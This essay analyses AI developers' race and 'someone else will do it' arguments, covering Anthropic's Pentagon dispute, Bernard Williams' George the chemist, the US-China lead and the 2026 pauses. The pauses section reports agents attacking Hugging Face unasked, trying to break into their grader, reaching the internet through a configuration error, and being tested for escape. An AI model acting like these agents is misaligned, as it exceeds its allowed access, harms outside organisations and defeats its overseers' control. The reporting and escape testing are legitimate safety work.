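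OpenAI ended up with a limit on surveillance about as strong as Anthropic's. Its first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. On 2 March OpenAI announced that the department had agreed to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Existing law did not rule out this use of bought data, as Amodei had pointed out four days earlier. A lawyer could still find loopholes in words such as "deliberate". But the new clause goes further than Anthropic's in one respect, because it is not limited to *mass* surveillance.

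OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker. The department's main directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each attack, so a weapon could be fully autonomous and still comply with the contract. To prevent this, OpenAI relies on keeping its models in the cloud, and says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. This is probably true of a drone that has to work without a connection, but a weapon with a dependable link could presumably take instructions from a remote model.

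OpenAI's means of enforcement look stronger than Anthropic's, if they work as described. OpenAI also says its contract holds the department to today's standards even if laws and policies change. But the clauses it has published give a date for the weapons directive but not for "Department policy" in general, which the department can rewrite.

The two sides explain differently why Anthropic did not sign. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes a senior official, Jeremy Lewin, saying that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". In a leaked memo in the court record, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". Lewin was writing before the March additions, and Michael's email suggests that the gap between Anthropic and the department was small by 4 March. The remaining disagreement may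 have been as much about trust and public criticism as about wording.

### Whether refusing made a difference

The department found other suppliers easily. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, that xAI, Google and six other companies had agreed by 1 May to supply the department's classified systems. Switching to them took longer. According to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker, the military used Claude in the Iran war after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, and the government kept discussing Claude Mythos with Anthropic after calling the company a security risk.

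But Anthropic was willing to supply a model and refused only two uses of it, and nobody has shown publicly that a rival supplied a model for either. If OpenAI's contract works as OpenAI says, the department obtained little or nothing on domestic surveillance that Anthropic had not already offered. This is weak evidence, because much of the work is secret and most of the other suppliers' terms are unknown. Still, in this case rivals could replace Anthropic for the work it was willing to do, while it remains an open question whether they would do the work it refused.

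Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's own estimate that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company could evidently bear the loss, since it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude. But Anthropic could not have counted on either in February, when Hegseth was threatening to cut it off from every company that sells to the military.

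The episode is a harder test of the influence premise than most, because a rival that matched Anthropic would have lost a large customer. No rival is known to have refused the department's terms. OpenAI adopted limits on the same subjects, asked the department to offer its terms to every lab, and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI now supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. Anthropic's refusal probably improved its rivals' terms without persuading any of them to turn down the work.

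Anthropic's refusal has not yet changed the law as the company would like. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such protections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push for further additions to the year-end bill. The appeals court's ruling has had a more immediate effect. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a filing in which 17 former officials argue that developers will avoid setting safeguards if any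 safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. If they are right, Anthropic's refusal may have made it riskier for the next company to refuse.

### George the chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a man with a similar choice, in his half of the book *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. His wife works to support them, which puts the family under strain. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, but George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will stay open even if George refuses, and that the post will go to someone with no such scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal. He admits that he wants George to have the post partly because this other candidate alarms him.

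The older chemist makes the frontier argument on a small scale. Someone will do the work, George is more careful than his rival, and by taking the post he can slow the research down. Williams thinks utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, implies that George should accept and that this answer is obvious, but he doubts that it is even correct.

Williams traces the problem to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, whether George or the other man does the weapons research makes no difference in itself to George's decision. Williams objects that if George must set aside a commitment central to his life whenever a more zealous man would do the work instead, his actions follow from other people's projects and no longer from his own beliefs. Williams calls this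 a loss of integrity. He means more than guilt, which a utilitarian can add to the calculation and still tell George to take the job.

Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences. In his 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, he too considers a scientist who takes a job in chemical and biological warfare because someone else would otherwise do it. Glover points out that if this excuse is good enough, it also excuses a hired assassin who would be replaced. He does not reject the excuse in every case, but he finds that people who use it often overlook side effects. Taking the job may change the person who takes it, and one person's refusal or acceptance can influence what others do.

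He also distinguishes the replaceability argument from the excuse that a contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, a hundred hungry villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits each steal one bowl. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice what any one bandit took, yet the village again loses all its food. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. This is a good answer to a company that calls its share of a danger negligible. It doesn't settle George's case, because the bandits' thefts add up, whereas George would only take another man's place.

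Glover discusses a principle he takes from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world, but not through me. Amodei's offer to help with the handover to another supplier is close to this in spirit. Glover is wary of holding the principle absolutely, since someone who does may care more about clean hands than about the people who get hurt.

A consequentialist can object to Williams that if the zealous chemist would really develop a deadlier weapon, its victims suffer for the sake of George's integrity, and his refusal does not help them. The consequentialist can add that Williams makes refusal look pointless by stipulating that the other chemist will certainly take the post and do worse. In real cases the replacement may be slower, less able or more restrained than anyone expected, and a public refusal may change the terms for everyone. A consequentialist might therefore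 approve of Anthropic's decision, but that would depend on facts such as the strength of OpenAI's surveillance clause. For Williams, the decision could be right even if OpenAI had signed without any limits.

Williams was writing about a person, and it is less obvious that a company has integrity to lose. Anthropic told the court that giving up its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". This argument has some force on behalf of employees who joined because of that purpose, but much less on behalf of shareholders.

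### Refusing a use but not a capability

Anthropic accepts the older chemist's reasoning when it builds frontier models but rejects it for these two uses. If autonomous weapons are coming and a careless rival would build worse ones, the frontier argument seems to imply that Anthropic should take the contract and make them as safe as it can.

Anthropic's best answer is that the department wanted it to give up the limits that would have made it a more careful supplier. In George's case, the older chemist wants him to take the post because he would do less harm there than his rival. If the laboratory also required George to work with the rival's zeal, he could do no good by accepting, and the salary would be his only reason to do so. In the earlier notation, taking part can reduce the risk by *b* only if a developer is free to act on its care. A consequentialist can accept this answer too, because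 it doesn't appeal to conscience. Its weakness is that OpenAI seems to have obtained terms that left it some control, and Anthropic might have been able to do the same. By leaving, Anthropic also lost whatever good it was doing in the rest of the department's work.

Another answer is that mass surveillance wrongs particular people, whereas building a powerful model creates a risk of harm that may never occur. Many people think knowingly helping with a wrong is worse than risking harm. This supports the limit on surveillance better than the limit on weapons, which Amodei based mainly on concerns about reliability. The answer is also awkward for Anthropic, given how seriously it takes the risk of catastrophe. George would not have accepted the distinction, because he objected to doing the research itself, even if someone else would use the weapon.

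Critics may suspect a simpler explanation: Anthropic lost a customer by refusing these uses, but it would lose its place at the frontier if it refused to build stronger models. This is probably partly true, since companies find it easier to keep principles that leave most of their business intact. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic risked far more than one contract in February.

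The distinction between capabilities and uses is defensible mainly because the department wanted to remove Anthropic's means of being careful. But it limits the arguments Anthropic can make elsewhere. A company that turns down work while offering to help its replacement take over has accepted that "someone else will do it" is not a sufficient reason to do something. When it builds a more dangerous model, it needs to show that it can improve the outcome in ways the next developer would not.

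## The claim that democracies must stay ahead of China

Companies often name a country as the rival when they explain why they cannot slow down. When Google dropped its pledge on weapons, it wrote that democracies should lead in AI. Amodei denies that one company has to finish before the others, but he thinks democracies have to stay ahead of China. The argument has the same premises as before, except that "we" now means the United States and its allies, and the careless rival is a state.

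The fear here is that an authoritarian government might build AI that does exactly what the government wants, whereas the fear about a careless company is that its AI might not do what its developers want. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. It adds that a government could use a model's new military abilities within weeks.

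The argument would therefore still apply even if a Chinese lab were perfectly careful. Its care might even make matters worse, since a government needs AI it can reliably control to repress people with it. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, fear of what a rival would do with AI counts as enmity, which leads whoever is ahead to take more risks.

### Two scenarios and a Senate hearing

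Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, when it expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't have a model comparable to the best American model of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set rules. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese government adopts AI faster than its rivals do, and Chinese companies sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the world.

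The company also cites the risk of accidents. If the United States and China are level, it says, developers in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It argues that talks with China on safety would go better if the United States were well ahead.

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. But it sees a limited period in which to "lock in" a lead, which amounts to a deadline.

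Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, had put a blunter case to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He granted that China was stronger in other respects. It had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and it trained far more scientists and engineers. He wanted the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible", but a country that always wants the largest possible lead will never give up any of it for safety.

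### A lead to spend

Amodei gave a more careful reason for wanting a lead in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. He said he still worried about racing. If the United States and China were level at every stage, each would have good reason to keep going, because the technology has so much economic and military value. Opponents of American safety laws would say that China would jump ahead, and Amodei thought they would be right. But if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be in front.

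A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei accepted that speeding up leaves less time to be careful. Export controls appeal to him because they widen the gap without reducing that time. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

This reasoning supports export controls much better than it supports labs staying at the frontier. The controls slow China whatever American companies do, and the longer the lead they create, the less reason those companies have to hurry. Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence could support export controls too.

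A single company cannot use a national lead to slow down, because its American competitors would carry on. Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law can bind all Western companies, whereas the United States and China live in "Hobbesian international anarchy". Using the lead to slow down therefore requires domestic regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring outside testing of the strongest models and giving the government power to block their release.

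The US government has shown little interest in using its lead to make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States will stay ahead of China and everyone else. His administration has cited the danger of falling behind competitors as a reason not to regulate. It has also repeatedly loosened the export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Chhabra had asked it not to do. By Amodei's reasoning, loosening the controls is a mistake because it shortens the lead without making AI any safer.

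Anthropic says Chinese officials and state media have called the controls futile, and it suspects them of trying to influence American policy. But in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in key technologies and to "firmly seize the initiative in AI", in remarks that Chhabra quoted to the Senate.

### How far behind China is

Anthropic estimates that the best American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but calls such estimates uncertain. Epoch AI has measured a related gap, between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. On its general capability index, it puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in its earlier estimate. Its October page *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag on cyber tasks.

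| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general capability, earlier estimate | 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, general capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model on cyber tasks (GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai) | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight models, judging photographs of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| China behind the United States, Anthropic's goal for 2028 | 12–24 months |
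| China behind the United States, Amodei's example | 24 months |

None of Epoch AI's figures compares the two countries directly. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models to themselves, so the real gap may be smaller, but American companies also have unreleased models. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that outside hosting services may run the open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

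The difference in computing power is much larger. Chhabra testified that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's and that their makers produced perhaps a hundred times as many. Together, these figures imply an advantage of about 400 to 1. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power made by the Chinese company Huawei in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's, a ratio of 25 to 1. It also cites a study estimating that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The estimates measure different things (what each side makes and what it can obtain), but their range shows how uncertain the ratio is.

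Anthropic says Chinese labs can stay only months behind with far less computing power because Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them in foreign data centres, and train their models on the outputs of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. In one case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If Anthropic is right, closing these routes would lengthen the lead considerably.

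Following may also be easier than leading. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses the possibility that each further step at the frontier requires more investment than catching up does. If so, tighter controls would lengthen the lead by less than the ratio of computing power suggests. One could tell the two explanations apart by closing the loopholes and seeing whether the lag grew, but the loopholes are still open.

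The best evidence that export controls work is that executives at leading Chinese labs name chips as their main constraint. In 2025, Amodei thought the controls could stop a company from getting a million chips, though he did not expect them to stop it from getting tens of thousands, as DeepSeek had. He partly accepted Nvidia's objection that the controls would help Huawei, because he thought China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period to end by 2030, so he considered that too late to matter.

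Anthropic competes with the companies that these controls hold back, and it chose many of the numbers used in this debate, which is a reason to want independent estimates. But Nvidia, which argues against the controls, has an equally clear interest in selling chips.

### What four to seven months would buy

Amodei's example uses a quarter of the lead, which is one month of a four-month lead or about seven and a half weeks of a seven-month lead. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical capability, so a developer in a hurry already takes about a month. Anthropic needed at least seven months to build its ASL-3 safeguards. That work would have used up even the longer lead and left the countries level, which is the situation Amodei most wants to avoid.

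A lead of this length is more useful for preparing defences. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos in April 2026. If open-weight models trail by six or seven months, attackers could download a similarly capable model in October or November. They might have to wait longer, since Mythos was well above the capability trend.

The gap also affects whether a single company can pause. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of the next American company and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. If the leader alone stops for three months, the second American company moves into first place, and the American lead falls from six months to four, where it stays even if the pause lasts longer. While American companies remain this close to one another, a company that cites China as its reason for not pausing alone has much more to fear from its American competitors than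 from Chinese ones.

A pause that bound every American company would set the country back the full three months. The argument about China therefore applies mainly to national rules and is weakest when a company uses it to explain its own conduct.

### Losing control of the winning system

Some critics of the state version accept most of its assumptions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that states are rational and know this, and argues that these assumptions make racing a terrible idea.

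A system that could defeat every army in the world would also threaten the survival of the state that built it if that state lost control of it. A state could gain such a decisive advantage only if capabilities rose too suddenly for rivals to keep up. A rise that sudden would also make losing control more likely, because it would leave less time to work out how to control the system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. Testing a model for dangerous abilities achieves little if nobody will hold the model back when it fails. They also respond to the claim that faster progress helps safety because it gives researchers better models to study. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, so they will have learned less by the time models reach any given level of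 capability. Faster progress toward AI systems that do safety research does not help either, unless the country also devotes a larger share of its effort to safety, and racing creates pressure to reduce that share.

Many who want democracies to stay ahead of China agree that a close race is dangerous, and they propose a lead as the remedy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead to do extra safety work at the critical time. He argued that it could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumed the government would want to do this, and that the Trump administration has instead sought dominance and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

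This is a problem with the present government more than with the idea, and a later government might behave differently. But anyone who defends a lead on these grounds should be able to explain how much of that lead the country would give up and who would decide. Amodei did give a figure, six months, but only as an example.

### Provoking the rival

A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to interfere. Katzke and Futerman argue that this creates a dilemma for an American project. If China can steal the project's research, China will keep up and the project will have gained little. If China can't steal it, China may attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeds. They see three ways out of this dilemma. China might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States has no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress,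 but that seems impossible for such a large project. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race is close and leaves no time for safety.

By this reasoning, the commanding lead that Anthropic hopes for would give China the most reason to attack. Anthropic instead expects an overwhelming advantage to deter aggression. Both views could be right at different stages, since an advantage may provoke aggression while a country is still acquiring it but deters aggression once the country has it.

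Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. They think governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. The danger of war is greater because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, and it would grow further if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

A milder form of provocation is persuading China to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, it will build. But the 20% depends partly on what China expects the United States to do.

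Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the choice as a table of payoffs. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoffs for racing to reflect the risks and the doubt that racing would lead to dominance. These are the resulting payoffs to one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

They intend the numbers only as a ranking. Even so, racing in this table is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their claim that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. If the numbers are taken at face value and racing would make the rival certain to race too, holding back is better if the chance that the rival responds by also holding back is more than one in three.

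Katzke and Futerman's payoffs favour restraint more strongly. They give each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, even if it can't influence the rival. The two papers differ mainly over how good it is to win. Katzke and Futerman think a state that wins unopposed is still much worse off than if nobody had raced.

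If China is not racing towards superintelligence, the United States would start the race it fears by trying to stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no such race was under way, since governments were investing fairly little in frontier models and researchers still moved between countries. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues cited the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Anthropic points instead to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. Beijing can be spending that much without racing to superintelligence. Xi clearly wants China to be strong in AI, as most governments want for their countries, but this does not show that he is trying to build superintelligence first.

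There is some evidence that American progress alarms people in China. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who responded to Mythos by comparing China to someone sharpening swords while the other side sets up a Gatling gun. Anthropic presents this as a sign of how far ahead American AI has moved. It also illustrates a security dilemma, in which one country sees another's defensive programme as a threat.

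The objection about provocation applies less to export controls than to a crash programme. Katzke and Futerman distinguish racing to superintelligence from keeping a general technological advantage, which they do not oppose. Amodei's position is between the two, as he favours export controls and some acceleration. He has written that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A Chinese official who read that might conclude that China must not fall that far behind.

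Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed deterrence as an alternative. Each state would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks at first and missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time but would not work for long. Algorithms and chips would keep improving until a project no longer needed a data centre large enough to target. And if projects became secure against cyberattack, states could threaten them only with missiles.

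### Power at home

The state version of the argument assumes that powerful AI is safer if a democracy controls it. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI strong enough to dominate other countries could also dominate its own. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country and could carry out a coup much more easily. A race increases this risk because developers have to work quickly and in secret, so the public has little say. The United States could therefore lose its own democracy even if it defeated an authoritarian rival.

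Amodei shares this worry, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI will soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and limit how the government uses data it buys about citizens. He would also require members of his proposed coalition of democracies to reject AI-powered repression.

The difficulty is that he wants democracies to secure their lead now, while most of these protections are still proposals. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the danger is plausible, since the government tried to make the company drop its limit on mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute also partly supports the other side, because Anthropic could refuse in public, sue, and win in one of two courts, and a Chinese company that defied its government could probably do none of this. It is reasonable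 to think that the United States is less likely than China to misuse powerful AI. But racing increases the risk of American misuse, so that risk still counts against racing even if it is the smaller one.

### How careless Chinese developers are

Anthropic offers several pieces of evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American models. An independent assessment found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused far fewer requests about CBRN weapons than American frontier models did. Chinese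 labs also often release capable open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

The jailbreak result is the strongest evidence because it measures how a model behaves rather than how much its developer publishes. The gap is too large for small differences in testing to explain, but it concerns a single model, and a US government body ran the test. Open release is a real difference in practice, though some Western companies also release models openly.

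The Future of Life Institute graded all three Chinese companies below the leading American labs, but it graded two of them above xAI and ranked Mistral, a French company, last. The institute credited Chinese regulation for much of Z.ai's rating, so that regulation seems to make at least some developers more careful.

Chinese officials' views are harder to establish. They welcomed the Beijing scientists' red lines in 2024, according to the account mentioned earlier. Amodei had heard that when American delegations sought to discuss AI safety, the Chinese showed little interest, though he had not been there. Anthropic acknowledges that more researchers in China's labs and policy institutes now worry about the risks, but says their concern has not yet produced safety practices like those in American labs.

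Overall, the evidence supports the claim that several leading Chinese labs are less careful than the leading American ones. It does not show that they would stay that way, or that carelessness is Chinese state policy. The United States could reduce the danger of a Chinese accident without giving up its lead by sharing what it learns about safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that it did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Sharing such methods would help prevent accidents, but it would not remove the fear of authoritarian power, and some of the methods would also make AI more obedient to the Chinese government.

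## The pauses of 2026 and the proposals to slow down together

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on their strongest models, without waiting for China or each other. According to the frontier argument, a developer that does this loses the lead to a more careless one and makes nobody safer. The pauses were a weak test of that prediction. Afterwards both companies began proposing ways for all developers to slow down together.

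### What the companies held back

In July a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking skills attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. They also tried to break into the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group behaving the same way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

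KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists milder incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Each company's models had broken into at least one outside organisation during tests, so none of the three could claim that its own care had prevented this kind of accident.

| Developer | What it held back | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June |
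| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Halted on 28 September |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | From November, until it gets better at detecting misuse |
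| Anthropic | Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety during its August pause. The September pause followed a new incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

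Anthropic says it is delaying its own next model to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, is moving more than 100 others, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

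Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But it also notes that in October Anthropic told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, though Anthropic alone will decide when it ends.

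### Whether anyone took the lead

Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Google may well have planned these releases before its rivals paused, so they don't show that it sped up in response, only that it didn't noticeably slow down.

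The companies that paused also continued developing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but OpenAI has not put a figure on it. By late November OpenAI was publishing measurements of GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model, so its research had evidently continued.

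WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. Part of the rise may have come from funds that had to buy the shares because Anthropic was joining a major index that day. Still, a company that fears losing its investors if it slows down has some reason to worry less.

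The prediction is that a developer that holds back will lose its lead, and that someone careless will take it. The hold on Mythos is the best evidence on the first point because it lasted about four months. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI overtook Mythos on cyber tasks within five months of Anthropic's announcement. But Anthropic used Mythos itself and supplied it to selected defenders throughout the hold, so it gave up sales more than research, and OpenAI might have caught up as quickly without the hold.

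There is much less evidence for the second part. The companies best placed to gain were OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which the Future of Life Institute graded only a little below Anthropic. Nothing suggests that xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, the companies it graded F, took the lead because Anthropic or OpenAI waited. If a pause mainly puts a careful lab behind another fairly careful one, it does far less harm than proponents of the frontier argument assume.

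These were weak tests, however. Eleven days is less than a fifth of a two-month lead, and no rival could raise money, buy chips and train a model in that time. The two leaders also stopped only part of their work, and they paused within a few months of each other, which made both less likely to fall behind.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a harder test. It is about two-thirds of a two-month lead, or a third of a four-month one. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the company is giving up roughly as much progress as it used to make in twelve weeks. But any loss will show only when the next Claude arrives later than it would have, probably some way into 2027. A fair test would also need a leading lab to announce in advance that it will stop for longer than its lead, and to let outsiders confirm that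 it has. Observers could then see whether its rivals speed up, carry on or slow down too.

### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently or deceive anyone much, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research. OpenAI's eleven days offer modest support for this, because the company spent them finding and fixing real flaws.

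In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on the treaties covering intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* said the suggestion had few specifics. Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack, which he urged every frontier company to treat as if it had been its own. His essay links its central phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of frontier labs.

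He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
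3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The first replies were friendly and brief. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed on pacing and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither man endorsed the whole plan. With his addition, Musk rejected most of it, because Amodei is worried about how fast companies improve their models, whether or not they sell them.

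Altman's promise supports the influence premise, because a rival matched one of Anthropic's commitments within days. Giving outsiders employee-like access also imposes more on a lab than publishing another policy does. But that access doesn't delay anything by itself.

In November, in Part 2, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation.

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
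| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or third parties they license, test the models and can block unsafe ones |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check safety practices inside each company |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop its successor |
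| Pacing the frontier | Nobody trains or deploys a model above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security |

He wants these to be a minimum that individual states could exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes.

The last principle is close to the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February, but Amodei now wants Congress to apply it to every company, which the frontier argument allows. The rule would force any company that failed to meet the standard to pause, although he still describes pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He is presumably rejecting only a general halt that would apply regardless of the state of safety.

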